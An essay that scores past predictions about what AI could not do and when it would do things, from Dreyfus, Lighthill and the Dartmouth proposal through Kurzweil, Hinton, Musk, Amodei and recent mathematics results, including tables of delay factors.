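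Dreyfus was right that programmers could not write down every relevant fact, but he wrongly assumed that a digital computer can use only what somebody has made explicit. A neural network needs no such list, because it is a program that learns from examples by adjusting a very large number of numerical weights. Dreyfus had quoted the mathematician Claude Shannon's hope for a computer that would work with "patterns, concepts, and vague similarities", but he insisted that it could not be digital. Engineers eventually got digital computers to do something close to this by changing the software.

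Dreyfus expanded his criticism into a book, *What Computers Can't Do* (1972), and later said he had never claimed that AI's achievements were impossible. Armstrong and colleagues dismiss this, because the 1965 paper strongly suggests that progress had a limit. His denial is reasonable for chess but hard to reconcile with "totally intractable". According to the encyclopedia article *Hubert Dreyfus's views on artificial intelligence*, Dreyfus said in 2007, "I figure I won and it's over—they've given up". Many researchers had indeed given up on hand-written rules. In 2012, neural networks began to beat other methods of recognising images.

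### Lighthill on the combinatorial explosion

In a 1973 report for Britain's Science Research Council, the mathematician James Lighthill wrote that no part of AI research had produced "the major impact that was then promised". He blamed the combinatorial explosion. A program with ten options at each step faces ten billion sequences after ten steps, so methods that work on toy problems fail on real ones. In a televised debate the same year, he argued that the general-purpose robot was a mirage. Britain sharply cut its funding for AI research after the report.

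Lighthill's account of the field's results up to 1973 was largely fair, and the combinatorial explosion he described is real. But it defeats only programs that have no good way of choosing which options to examine. In 2016 AlphaGo, a program that had learned from examples which moves were worth examining, beat one of the world's best players at Go, a game with far more possible positions than chess.

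Lighthill's claim that the general-purpose robot is a mirage has held up better. Rodney Brooks co-founded iRobot, which has put tens of millions of cleaning robots into homes. In *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, Brooks (2026) reported that no laboratory had shown a household robot that could find its way around a cluttered home and handle even a single step. He excluded small four-legged robots, which he considers unsafe around children. Lighthill gave no date, so his claim is still open after more than fifty years.

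### Can a machine learn the world from text?

Most of the recent claims about what AI cannot do concern language models, neural networks that learn by predicting the next word in enormous amounts of text. The linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argued in *Climbing towards NLU* (2020) that "a system trained only on form has a priori no way to learn meaning". They used "form" to mean the text itself, and "meaning" to mean the link between words and what a speaker intends to convey about something outside language.

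Bender and Koller illustrated this with an octopus. Two people stranded on separate islands send each other messages through an undersea cable. A clever octopus taps the cable, learns which messages tend to follow which, and starts impersonating one of the people. It manages small talk, but then the other person writes that a bear is attacking and asks what to do with some sticks. The octopus has never encountered a bear or a stick, so Bender and Koller argued that it could not help. They gave a similar request to GPT-2, a language model from 2019, and it produced useless advice.

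Current chatbots handle the request easily, so the story turned out to be a poor prediction of what language models would be able to say. One reason is that the octopus heard only two people, while language models train on a large part of the internet, which contains plenty of advice about bears. The story's argument about meaning is harder to judge, because under Bender and Koller's definition a sensible answer does not prove understanding. Many newer systems also learn from images and from people's ratings of their answers, so the claim about learning from form alone does not apply to them.

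If you push a table, an object on it moves too. In a January 2022 interview, Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, said that no text explains this and that a language model, even a "GPT-5000", was "never gonna learn about this". Within about a year, OpenAI's chatbots were correctly answering what happens to the object.

LeCun's example was too easy. People rarely write that objects on a table move with it, but they write about spilled drinks, trays and moving trains, and a model can combine these. The example shows only that text contained more about physics than he thought. He still holds his broader view that text alone will not produce human-level intelligence, and in late 2025 he announced that he was leaving Meta to start a company that trains AI on video and other data about the physical world.

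### Planning and unfamiliar puzzles

The computer scientist Subbarao Kambhampati and colleagues wrote in 2024 that language models "cannot, by themselves, do planning or self-verification". They had good evidence, since only about 12% of GPT-4's plans for standard planning problems, such as restacking a set of blocks, were correct.

They also had a good explanation. A language model does roughly the same amount of computation for each word it produces, however hard the problem is. A hard planning problem may require searching through many possibilities, so a model that answers straight away can't do that search.

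The argument's weak point is its assumption that the model answers "straight away". In September 2024 OpenAI released o1-preview, which had learned by trial and error to write out a long chain of reasoning before it answered. Each word still took a fixed amount of computation, but the model could write thousands of words on a hard problem and few on an easy one. When Kambhampati's own group tested it, it solved 97.8% of the ordinary block problems and 52.8% of versions that disguised the same problems with unfamiliar words.

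Kambhampati responded by treating o1 as a different kind of system, a "large reasoning model". That is consistent with his earlier claim, which the words "by themselves" limited to one method. But a reader who had taken "language models can't plan" as a guide to what AI products would soon do would have been wrong within the year. Todd (2026) reports in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* that by April 2026, AI agents were completing software tasks that take people about three hours, with an 80% success rate. Such tasks require at least some planning.

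ARC-AGI, a set of puzzles that the software engineer François Chollet published in 2019, had a similar history. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver must work out the rule that turns one grid into the other and apply it to a new grid. Chollet designed the puzzles so that memorised answers would not help. He argued that making language models larger would not be enough, and for years the scores supported this view. GPT-3 scored 0% in 2020 and GPT-4o about 5% in 2024. In December 2024 OpenAI's o3, another reasoning model, scored 75.7% within the test's cost limit and 87.5% with far more computation.

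Chollet called this a genuine breakthrough but said it did not amount to human-level general intelligence. He had been right about size, since the jump came from a new way of training and using the models. In 2025 he and his colleagues published a harder version of the test, on which the best systems at first scored a few per cent. Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think reached 84.6% on it in February 2026.

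In *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), researchers at Apple tested reasoning models on puzzles and reported "a complete accuracy collapse" once the puzzles passed a certain size. One puzzle was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the solver moves a stack of discs between three pegs, one disc at a time, and never puts a larger disc on a smaller one. The shortest solution for *n* discs takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so 10 discs need 1,023 moves and 15 need 32,767. The models did well with a few discs and failed with many, even when the researchers gave them the procedure to follow.

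Critics soon pointed out that some of the failures had other causes. The longest solutions exceeded the models' limit on answer length, and some of the river-crossing puzzles had no solution. The models also had to write out every move, whereas a model that can write and run a program needs only a few lines of code to solve the Tower of Hanoi with any number of discs. People who had to recite 32,767 moves would make mistakes too, but a model that can't reliably follow a procedure it has been given still has a weakness.

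The psychologist Gary Marcus had made a more general claim in a March 2022 essay, "Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall". He argued that larger models were getting better at predicting words but that this would not bring reliable reasoning or truthfulness, for which AI would also need explicit symbols and rules. In November 2024 he said that language models had reached "a point of diminishing returns". Todd, however, describes a faster trend that began that same year and continued through 2026, with progress from larger training runs, learning by trial and error, longer reasoning and better software around the models. Marcus can fairly say that several of these are additions to the plain scaling he criticised, but anyone who expected the wall to stop AI's progress has been wrong so far.

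### "Pure fantasy"

The exchange between Marcus and Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, is easier to judge because it included a date. In a podcast recorded on 5 June 2025, according to the episode notes from Moonshots (2025), Schmidt said people would likely see "world class mathematicians emerge in the next one year that are AI based". According to the transcript, Singju Post's *What Artificial Superintelligence Will Actually Look Like* (2025), he reasoned that mathematics and programming have smaller vocabularies than ordinary language and that a computer can practise both without data from the outside world, so progress depends mainly on electricity.

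A few days after the podcast appeared on 17 July, Google DeepMind and OpenAI announced that their systems had reached the gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a competition for school students. In *DeepMind and OpenAI achieve IMO Gold. What does it all mean?*, the computer scientist Ernest Davis and Marcus (2025) called the results "awfully impressive" but Schmidt's forecast "pure fantasy". They argued that an AI system had proved only one theorem of even middling importance on its own, the Robbins conjecture in 1996, and that tying for 27th place in a school competition would "not immediately change that".

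Sixteen days before Schmidt's year ended on 5 June 2026, OpenAI announced that an internal model had found a counterexample to the unit distance conjecture, which the mathematician Paul Erdős posed in 1946. Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026) describes how the result shook mathematicians. In July, an AI model resolved the Jacobian conjecture, a problem from 1939 (Roytburg, *Mathematicians grapple with a 'very rapid and very unsettling change'*, 2026). Todd writes that by October AI had solved hundreds of other important open problems.

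Schmidt never said what would count as a world-class mathematician. One famous counterexample may not be enough, and if it isn't, his predicted date was a few months too early. Either way, the forecast came true on time or very nearly, so calling it "pure fantasy" was wrong.

Davis and Marcus had evidence of rapid progress. Their article notes that DeepMind's system had earned a silver medal the year before, but only after people translated the questions for it and let it exceed the time limit. In 2025 DeepMind's new system took the exam under the same conditions as the students. Davis and Marcus gave more weight to the three decades when AI had proved almost nothing important than to its enormous improvement in one year.

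When the unit distance result came out, *Checking the math behind OpenAI and Anthropic's latest headlines* (Marcus, 2026) called it "clearly impressive" and advised people to read the fine print. In another post, Marcus objected to the assumption that success on "highly verifiable problems in math" carries over to everything else. The objection is reasonable, because a computer can check a proof far more easily than a business plan. But it differs from his 2025 claim, which was about mathematics.

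The mathematician Daniel Litt was more careful and still underestimated the pace. After the same Olympiad results, he asked whether an AI proof of the Riemann hypothesis was "clearly on the horizon" and answered "Obviously not", in a comment reproduced by Willison (2025). He listed possible obstacles, such as long-term planning and a lack of training data, but added that some or all of them might be solved soon. Fourteen months later, in September 2026, AI seems to have solved a comparably famous problem, about the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow, according to Todd. Litt had said only that a proof of the Riemann hypothesis was not clearly coming, which was defensible on the evidence at the time. In 2025 he had also bet that AI would not be able to write a paper worthy of a leading mathematics journal, and Be Giant's *Why this prof bet against AI's math skills* reported in August 2026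 that he had conceded.

### Sceptical claims that have held up

On 1 January 2018, Brooks published a long list of dated predictions about self-driving cars, robots and space travel, and promised to score them every year until 2050. Many take the form "no earlier than", which makes them claims that something could not be done before a given date. In the summer of 2026, Brooks (2026) scored seven more in *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, some of them before their dates had arrived, and had 19 left to score.

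| What Brooks said would not happen | Not before | Position in mid-2026, according to Brooks |
|---|---|---|
| Electric cars reach 30% of US car sales | 2027 | Less than 8.5% in 2025 |
| Driverless taxis in 50 of the 100 biggest US cities | 2028 | Waymo in five major cities in 2025, aiming for ten in 2026 |
| A robot gives elderly people several kinds of physical help | 2028 | No reliable demonstration of even one kind |
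| A robot carries a parcel from the van to inside the front door | 2028 | No plausible demonstration |

Brooks thinks his predictions have held up well and that, if anything, he was a little too optimistic. For instance, he expected that by 2025 people could buy a conversational agent that remembers long-term context, and he doesn't think existing chatbots qualify. He also expected a "next big thing" in AI between 2023 and 2027. Language models arrived on schedule, but he admits he had no idea what the big thing would be.

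Brooks grades his own predictions, and one of his grades is open to dispute. He predicted that before 2032 no driverless taxi service in a major US city would let passengers choose where to get in and out. By any ordinary standard, Waymo already offers this. Brooks replies that the service is not what companies promised, because remote staff advise the cars and gig workers go out to shut doors that passengers leave open. He has a point about how much the cars rely on people. During a power cut across much of San Francisco in December 2025, so many Waymo cars requested human confirmation at dark traffic lights that they blocked junctions. But nobody sits in the driver's seat, and a stricter judge would mark the prediction wrong.

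Most of Brooks's correct predictions also concern wide use rather than feasibility. A prediction that a technology will be widely used "no earlier than" some date comes true if anything delays adoption, such as a lack of money, a change in subsidies or a company's loss of interest. His predictions about robots are better evidence about feasibility, because after eight years he can't find even a good laboratory demonstration.

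Marcus has also offered to be judged on specific tasks. On 31 May 2022 Marcus (2022) drafted a $100,000 bet against Elon Musk's claims about the future of AI. On 30 December 2024 he agreed a smaller one with Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI. The terms, in Marcus and Brundage, in *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, list ten tasks:

- follow a new film, and say what happened without inventing anything
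- answer questions about a new novel that go beyond the literal text
- write short biographies and obituaries without obvious invented facts
- learn almost any new video game within minutes or hours
- write persuasive legal briefs without inventing cases
- reliably write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code
- write Pulitzer-calibre books
- write Oscar-calibre screenplays
- make Nobel-calibre scientific discoveries
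- turn mathematical proofs from the literature into a form that a computer can check

Brundage wins if AI can do eight of the tasks by the end of 2027. A panel of judges will decide, and it may count a task as feasible even if nobody has built a system for it, if about $1 million of computing and ten person-weeks of work would be enough. Brundage pays $20,000 to charity if he loses, and Marcus pays $2,000 if Brundage wins, so the bet made sense for Brundage only if he thought his chance of winning was above 20/22, or 91%. At one point, forecasters on the Metaculus question *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage* gave Marcus an 83% chance.

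The bet has more than a year to run, and the judges have not ruled on any task. The list favours Marcus in one respect, because AI can do at most seven of the ten tasks if it fails at the books, the screenplays and the discoveries. Brundage therefore needs AI to succeed in at least one of these fields, where few people ever do. AI's work in mathematics in 2026 may qualify, if the judges accept it as scientific discovery. Several tasks that look easier require reliability. In April 2026 the best system finished three-hour software tasks 80% of the time. Such a system is useful but can't yet be relied on to write 10,000 lines without a bug. A win for Marcus would show that AI had not reached the bet's standard in three years, but it would be weak evidence about whether AI could do so in six.

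The sceptics' claim that language models invent facts has held up longest. Marcus included invented facts in three of the ten tasks. Brooks attributes them to the way a model learns which words are likely to come next, which leads it to produce something that sounds like an answer whether or not it is true. The first time he used ChatGPT, it gave him detailed instructions for using parts of Apple's software that did not exist. In January 2026 he could still point to lawyers and judges who had relied on cases that a model had made up.

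Those stories show that the problem persists but not how common it is. The error rate depends heavily on how readily a model declines to answer. OpenAI published figures in September 2025 for a test of short factual questions. Its older o4-mini almost never declined to answer and was wrong 75% of the time, while a small version of GPT-5 declined about half the questions and was wrong on 26%. The two gave nearly the same share of correct answers. Brooks thinks the remedy is what companies build around the models, such as links to real sources, and reports that coding assistants have improved a great deal this way. His claim is therefore also about a method, namely that a language model straight from training can't be trusted with facts.

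### Which grounds failed most often?

None of these sceptics had a theorem or physical law that ruled out the task itself. They mostly relied on weaker grounds, either that known methods failed or that nobody had managed the task.

| Claim | Ground | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Dreyfus: digital computers can't handle ordinary language | Nobody can list every relevant fact | Failed; networks learn without a list |
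| Lighthill: general-purpose robots are a mirage | Too many combinations to search | Still open, though the ground has weakened |
| Bender and Koller: text alone can't teach meaning | Text has no link to the world | The example failed; the question of meaning is unsettled |
| LeCun: a text model won't learn that objects move with tables | No text explains it | Failed within about a year |
| Kambhampati: language models can't plan by themselves | Fixed computation for each word | Reasoning models got round the limit |
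| Davis and Marcus: AI mathematicians within a year are fantasy | Almost no important theorems since 1996 | Failed within about a year |
| Brooks: no robot carer for the elderly before 2028 | Hardly any visible progress | Holding so far |

The argument that failed most often was that known methods couldn't do the task. In several cases the sceptic described a method correctly but treated it, or let readers treat it, as the only one. Dreyfus was right about hand-written rules, and Kambhampati was right about models that answer without working through the problem first. Finding another method took decades in Dreyfus's case and a few months in Kambhampati's.

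The argument that AI cannot do something because nobody has done it has a mixed record. It was a much better guide where the latest results still looked like the old ones. Davis and Marcus relied on it when they dismissed Schmidt's forecast about mathematics, although AI had gone from a silver medal to a gold in a year, under stricter conditions, and they were soon wrong. Brooks applied it to robots after watching them make almost no progress on the tasks he named, and he has been right for eight years.

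## When AI researchers and company leaders said something would be done soon, was it?

People who build AI have also made testable predictions, and they have given dates more often than the sceptics have. Over seventy years they have predicted that machines would play chess, prove theorems, read X-rays, drive cars and write software, at first within a decade and lately within months. Machines can now do most of these things at least in part, but few of the abilities arrived by the predicted date.

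### One summer at Dartmouth

In August 1955, four American researchers asked the Rockefeller Foundation to fund a summer project at Dartmouth College. Their application, *A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence* (McCarthy, Minsky and colleagues, 1955), gave artificial intelligence its name. It proposed that ten men spend two months working out how machines could use language, form concepts, solve problems "now reserved for humans" and improve themselves. The researchers thought a well-chosen group could make "a significant advance" on at least one of these problems.

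In 1955, four researchers proposed a summer project at Dartmouth, predicting that a selected group of scientists could make "a significant advance" on at least one problem in artificial intelligence. People often retell this as a promise to build a thinking machine in one summer. The forecast may have been right, since Allen Newell and Herbert Simon came to Dartmouth with a program that proved theorems in logic, although they had written it elsewhere. But it can't be scored, because nobody had defined "significant".

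Armstrong and colleagues judge the proposal more harshly, pointing out that every task on the list was far harder than it implied and that nobody had completed any of them by 2014. The clearest mistake McCarthy and his colleagues made in the proposal was to think the main obstacle was that nobody yet knew how to write the programs, although they accepted that computers might be too slow and small to imitate the higher functions of the brain. One of the four, Nathaniel Rochester, had designed the IBM 701, which had 73,728 bits of memory, or about nine kilobytes. A large language model can take up more than ten million times as much.

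Their confidence was reasonable at the time, according to Armstrong and colleagues. These people had a record of turning complicated problems into simple models that worked. Computers were already doing calculations that only very able people could do, so it was natural to assume they would soon manage things everyone can do, such as understanding a sentence. Researchers later discovered that tasks people find easy are often harder to program than tasks they find difficult.

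### Four predictions for 1968

Simon and Newell soon made predictions with deadlines. *Heuristic Problem Solving* (Simon and Newell, 1958) is a speech that Simon gave to a meeting of operations researchers in Pittsburgh on 14 November 1957. He said there were now machines "that think, that learn, and that create", and made four predictions for the next ten years.

| Prediction | What happened |
|---|---|
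| A computer will be world chess champion, unless the rules bar it | Deep Blue beat the champion in 1997 |
| A computer will discover and prove an important new theorem | A program proved the Robbins conjecture in 1996, but AI's first famous results came in 2026 |
| A computer will write music that critics accept as having considerable aesthetic value | Computers have composed music since the 1950s, but there is no agreed date for this |
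| Psychologists will express most of their theories as computer programs, or as descriptions of such programs | This has not happened |

The chess prediction came true after 39 years instead of within 10, a delay factor of 3.9. For the theorem prediction, the factor is 3.8 if the Robbins conjecture counts as important, and 6.8 if the first important theorem was the unit distance result of May 2026.

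Simon and Newell had some evidence for their predictions. Conversable Economist's *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (2020) reprints passages in which Simon mentions a program that had learned to tell two letters apart, a computer that designed small electric motors from customers' specifications, and another that played "a pretty fair game of checkers". A computer at the University of Illinois was composing music, which "a competent judge" had told him was interesting. Several machines could play rudimentary chess. He warned the audience that such programs were "still very few", but extrapolated from them anyway.

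Simon never regretted this. In September 1998 Rapaport and Simon (1998) exchanged emails about the chess forecast, and Simon described all four predictions as "a highly successful exercise in futurology". In the same position, he wrote, he would make them again for the same reasons. That is easier to defend if the predictions were about what computers could eventually do, since at least two of the four came true in that sense. But Simon had said "within ten years" four times, and anybody who had made plans for 1968 on the strength of it would have been badly misled. (Simon in 1965 and Minsky in 1970 also gave dates for machines with general human ability, and those dates passed too.)

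Chessprogramming Wiki's *Herbert Simon* quotes a chess expert who read about the program behind the chess forecast at the time and laughed, "because I knew too much about chess". He was recalling this long afterwards, when it was easy to claim he had been right. Still, he had a point. Simon knew what his programs could do, but the date depended just as much on how hard chess is, and a strong player could judge that better.

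### How many of Kurzweil's predictions came true?

Ray Kurzweil's book *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999) is unusually well suited to scoring because it contains long lists of predictions for particular years. They were all published before anyone knew which would come true, so the lists avoid the selection bias of collections of failed forecasts, which are chosen after the outcomes are known.

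Armstrong and colleagues divided the predictions for 2009 into 172 statements and recruited nine volunteers to judge them in random order. A statement counted as true if it was true by 2011. Of the 531 judgements, 27% were "true", 15% "weakly true", 14% "weakly false" and 32% "false", and the volunteers could not classify the rest. Armstrong and colleagues thought that 42% true or weakly true was impressive, because many statements were quite specific. A second group of volunteers, who did not judge the statements in random order, rated 57% false or weakly false.

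In two reviews of his own predictions, Kurzweil gave himself 102 out of 108 (94%) and 127 out of 147 (86%). He has a lot to lose from a low score. IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil's Slippery Futurism* describes businesses that depend on his reputation for foresight, including a school he co-founded that charged $15,000 for nine days of executive training.

Part of the gap may come from how the predictions were counted and interpreted, rather than from bias. A contributor to *Assessing Kurzweil the results* pointed out that Kurzweil and Armstrong split the book into predictions at different places, and that a sentence such as "X is Y" can mean that X is always, usually or at least once Y. For example, Kurzweil expected that by 2019 there would be computers in walls, tables, chairs, desks, clothing, jewellery and bodies. A judge who treats this as seven predictions can give him credit for smart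 rings and pacemakers, while a judge who treats it as one will probably mark it false. One reader who accepted a prediction only if every part was right put Kurzweil's success rate at 10–20%.

His predictions were less accurate over twenty years than over ten. When 34 volunteers judged 105 of his statements about 2019, about a quarter of their verdicts were "true" or "weakly true" and half were plain "false". The statement they rated most accurate was that society would still have an underclass. They were unanimous on only five statements, all of them false and most of them about virtual reality.

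Armstrong and colleagues concluded that Kurzweil's method was better than his judgement. He mostly assumed that computers would keep improving exponentially, and they did. He was less reliable about how people would use them, and his reviews of his own work suggest that he learned little from his mistakes.

### Radiologists

In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, whose research on neural networks later won him a Nobel Prize, said that people "should stop training radiologists now". He thought it "completely obvious" that deep learning, the kind of AI he had helped to invent, would do better than radiologists within five years.

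Hinton's statement about radiologists combined a forecast about software with advice about a profession. The advice was bad, because the shortage of radiologists would be worse if medical schools had followed it. According to AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), the number of radiologists in the United States grew 17% between 2014 and 2023, from 30,723 to 36,024. Researchers expect the supply to grow by another 26% by 2055 and still not meet demand.

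AI Forecast Ledger marks Hinton's whole forecast as missed because AI had not displaced radiologists by about 2021. But his forecast was about performance, and on that he did better. In a study published in January 2020, a Google system detected breast cancer on mammograms more accurately than any of six radiologists who read the same images. That study covered one task under test conditions, while a radiologist has to notice whatever is wrong with a patient, including things nobody was looking for. So AI met Hinton's forecast early for some kinds of image, but he was wrong if he meant everything that radiologists see.

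Reading images is also only part of a radiologist's job. Radiologists decide which scan a patient needs, discuss results with other doctors and carry out procedures. A hospital that can read scans faster may order more of them. Boys Who Cried AI, a website that collects failed and pending predictions, reports that radiologists use AI as an aid.

The investor Vinod Khosla made a similar forecast in 2012, when he said that technology would replace 80% of what doctors do within a decade. Boys Who Cried AI counts this as wrong because the number of doctors has grown. But Khosla's forecast was about doctors' tasks, and software could take over many of those while hospitals hired more doctors. Even so, there was no sign in 2022 that it had taken over anything like 80% of them.

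### Driverless cars

Chris Urmson, who led Google's self-driving car project, told an audience in 2015 that his eldest son was 11 and could start driving in four and a half years. He said his team was "committed to making sure that doesn't happen".

By 2020 Google's project, which had become Waymo, was carrying passengers without a driver in parts of Phoenix, Arizona. Urmson was very nearly right if he meant that his team would have a driverless car in use somewhere, but wrong if he meant that an ordinary American teenager would not need a driving licence. That second prediction would still be wrong today in most of the country.

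In April 2019 Elon Musk told Tesla's investors that the company would have over a million robotaxis on the road the next year. Six years later Tesla had a small paid service in Austin, with a human safety monitor in each car.

By November 2026 Waymo had a working robotaxi service, though it fell short of what optimists had forecast. It was giving more than half a million rides a week on city streets, according to Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (2026). By the company's own analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles, its cars were involved in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers. But on 11 November California barred them from freeways, after several had driven into a stretch closed for construction and one had tried to get round highway patrol cars holding back traffic. Waymo then stopped driverless freeway rides nationwide, for the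 second time that year.

The engineers of the 2010s were roughly right about when a car could first drive itself through an ordinary suburb, but their predictions of when it could do so nearly everywhere were much too early. Each new city has its own roads, weather and regulators, and a company that drives millions of miles will often encounter rare events like freeway closures.

### Amodei on code

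The most disputed recent forecast came from Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. In March 2025 he said AI would be "writing 90 percent of the code" in three to six months. He expected it to write essentially all code within a year, according to Intelligibberish's *AI Predictions Six Months Later* (2026).

Six months later, Amodei's forecast about AI-written code had not come true. The blogger jessicata, who collects AI predictions every year and grades the ones that have come due, marked it "false in the relevant sense". Her readers argued about which sense was relevant. Lines of code are easy to count, but a short script can produce millions of useless ones. The share of economically valuable code would be a better measure, since Amodei had been talking about jobs, but nobody keeps that statistic. In September 2026, AI Forecast Ledger also listed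 the forecast as missed.

Anthropic's own figures came closer. *80% Code Used In Claude Is Written By Claude, Claims Anthopic* (Ghosh, 2026) reported that in June 2026 Claude was writing more than 80% of the new production code that the company merged. In October Anthropic applied to sell shares to the public, and the 90% figure appeared in its filing, according to LeMagIT's *90 % du code de Claude est désormais écrit par Claude* (2026). An amended version of the filing, described in the Chinese news site 金融界's *Anthropic披露，2026年9月其代码库超90%贡献内容由Claude编写* (2026), said that Claude wrote over 90% of contributions to the company's code in September 2026, and that between July and September each engineer contributed more than 45 times as much code per day as in 2024.

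Anthropic therefore seems to have passed 90% between 15 and 18 months after Amodei spoke. His range was three to six months, so this took 2.5 to 3 times as long as the upper end and 5 to 6 times as long as the lower end.

This is the most favourable way to score him, because his forecast was about "the code" in general and Anthropic is an unusually easy case. It makes the tool and has strong reasons to use it. A bank with forty-year-old software may be far below 90%. Writing 90% of the code is also not the same as doing 90% of the work, because engineers still have to decide what to build and check the results. The second half of the forecast, essentially all code by March 2026, was not true even of Anthropic when the deadline passed.

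Amodei was still closer to the truth than anyone who dismissed his forecast as hype in September 2025 and expected programmers at a leading AI company to be typing most of their own code a year later. It would therefore be odd to treat the forecast as an ordinary failure.

### Altman on agents

In January 2025 Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, wrote that the first AI agents might "join the workforce" that year and materially change what companies produced. An agent is an AI system that carries out a multi-step task without a person directing each step. AI Forecast Ledger lists Altman's prediction as missed.

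Whether Altman was right depends on words he left vague. During 2025 many programmers began to hand whole tasks to agents, so something like this did happen in one occupation. Companies outside the software business whose output changed materially that year are much harder to find. Altman also wrote only that agents "may" do this, so a missed deadline would not prove him wrong.

Boys Who Cried AI quotes Altman saying at a conference in Sydney in May 2026 that he was "delighted to be wrong" about jobs. He had expected AI to have eliminated more entry-level office jobs by then. He thought that he and his colleagues had been "roughly right" about the technology and "pretty wrong" about its social and economic effects. Altman is not a neutral judge of whether he was right about the technology, but he was admitting an error in his own record on its effects. The forecasts about radiologists and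 cars show the same split between the technology and its effects.

### Musk on everything

In April 2024 Musk guessed that AI would be "smarter than any one human probably around the end of next year", meaning the end of 2025. On 31 August 2026 he wrote that AI would be able to do "anything digital" at a superhuman level by the end of 2027.

Marcus (2026), in *Elon Musk is on a prediction rampage*, compared the two forecasts and accused Musk of quietly moving the date back two years. The claims are not quite identical, since the newer one leaves out physical work. But Marcus is right that the first forecast had not come true by its deadline, and that Musk did not explain why before he set another. Marcus says he offered to bet a million dollars against each forecast and got no reply. Three weeks after the second forecast, Musk gave a less firm date of the end of 2027 or 2028, as Mehta (2026)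 reported in *Elon Musk Says AI Could Master Every Field By 2028*.

Marcus also complains that journalists repeat Musk's forecasts without looking up his old ones, which are easy to find. *Tracking Elon Musk Predictions* (2026), on the satirical website MuskOmeter, follows 94 of his predictions about cars, rockets and other subjects. It counts 8 that came true on time, 14 that came true late, 5 that partly came true, 46 that failed and 21 that are still pending. Such a site attracts people who enjoy his failures, so the proportions may be unfair to him.

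The same site calculates that his late predictions took twice as long to come true as he had said. This figure probably understates the delays because it leaves out the 46 failures, some of which will eventually come true after much longer delays.

### Delay factors

Some of the claims in the table have not come true. For these, the time elapsed so far gives a minimum delay factor, which will rise every month until the predicted event happens.

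| Forecast | Time allowed | Time taken | Delay factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simon and Newell, 1958: chess champion | 10 years | 39 years | 3.9 |
| Simon and Newell, 1958: important new theorem | 10 years | 38 or 68 years | 3.8 or 6.8 |
| Urmson, 2015: driverless rides in one area | 4.5 years | About 5.5 years | About 1.2 |
| Urmson, 2015: teenagers don't need a licence | 4.5 years | More than 11.7 years | At least 2.6 |
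| Musk, 2019: a million robotaxis | At most 1.7 years | More than 7.6 years | At least 4.4 |
| Musk, 2024: AI smarter than any one human | 20 months | More than 32 months | At least 1.6 |
| Amodei, 2025: AI writes 90% of code (at Anthropic) | 3 to 6 months | 15 to 18 months | 2.5 to 6 |
| Amodei, 2025: AI writes essentially all code | 12 months | More than 18 months | At least 1.5 |
| Schmidt, 2025: AI mathematicians of world class | 12 months | About 12 months | About 1, if one famous result is enough |
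| OpenAI, 2025: "more significant discoveries" | About 26 months | 6 to 11 months | 0.2 to 0.4 |

Dartmouth, Hinton's remark and Altman's agents are missing because there is no agreed date for them. It wouldn't make sense to average the column, because people remember these forecasts for different reasons and several rows depend on whether the forecast's wording is read generously or strictly.

The last row is an exception because OpenAI's forecast was too slow, by well over a year. In a statement that jessicata collected, OpenAI expected AI to make "very small discoveries" in 2026 and was "pretty confident" of more significant ones in 2028 and beyond. AI's results in mathematics between May and October 2026 already count as more significant discoveries.

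Todd judged company leaders less harshly than most of their critics did. In October 2026 he reviewed 18 months of forecasts and found that leaders were almost the only group who had expected too much of AI, "and only a little". His rule of thumb is that what they said would happen in six months took six to 18 months, or one to three times as long.

Todd was summing up an impression. He did not list every forecast that leaders had made and work out how late each one was. The period also favored the leaders, because AI improved faster in those months than almost anyone else had expected. In a slower period, the same promises would have looked much worse. The rule describes Amodei's forecast about code reasonably well if the deadline is the six-month end of his range, but it would have been no help with Musk's robotaxis.

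The rule also offers little guidance on forecasts of what AI will do to the economy, and company leaders have made several large ones that are still pending. Amodei said in 2025 that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs in one to five years. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, said in 2026 that most white-collar tasks would be fully automated in 12 to 18 months. Musk expects at least 100 million humanoid robots by 2031, and perhaps a billion. When Marcus asked Rodney Brooks about the robots, Brooks called the idea a "hallucination" and said that no humanoid robot at work today is even 1% as productive as a person.

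### Are they selling something?

Marcus's explanation for Musk's mistakes is that they are nearly always in the direction that raises the price of Musk's shares. An investor who believes that Tesla will have a million robotaxis next year will pay more for Tesla shares today, and by the time the forecast fails, Musk has made a new one.

Other leaders have similar incentives. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Anthropic had agreed to buy roughly $800 billion of computing by the time it filed to sell shares. It can pay for this only if AI keeps improving and customers keep buying it. Mowshowitz reads the company's core plan as using AI to build better AI, and Europa Press' *Claude ya escribe el 90 % del código de Anthropic* (2026) reports that Anthropic considers a drastic acceleration of this kind imminent. Investors have good reason to be careful with this forecast because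 it comes from the company selling them shares.

The 90% figure is more credible than the forecast, although both came from Anthropic. It describes something that had already happened, and it appears in Anthropic's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a filing under American securities law. People who bought a company's shares can sue if such a filing misstates a material fact, whereas a chief executive who is wrong in an interview loses a little credibility.

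A motive to exaggerate is not evidence that a particular forecast is wrong, and it can't explain the whole pattern. Simon and Newell had no shares to sell, yet their forecasts were further off than Amodei's. OpenAI had as much reason as anyone to promise great discoveries soon, but it promised small ones. Enthusiasm alone may explain much of the optimism, since the field attracts optimists.

Leaders also know things that outsiders don't, because they see models months before the public does and can watch how their own staff use them. In March 2025, Amodei could see how much of Anthropic's code Claude was already writing and how fast that share was growing. This was much stronger evidence about Anthropic than about programmers elsewhere, and it was almost no evidence of whether companies would hire fewer programmers.

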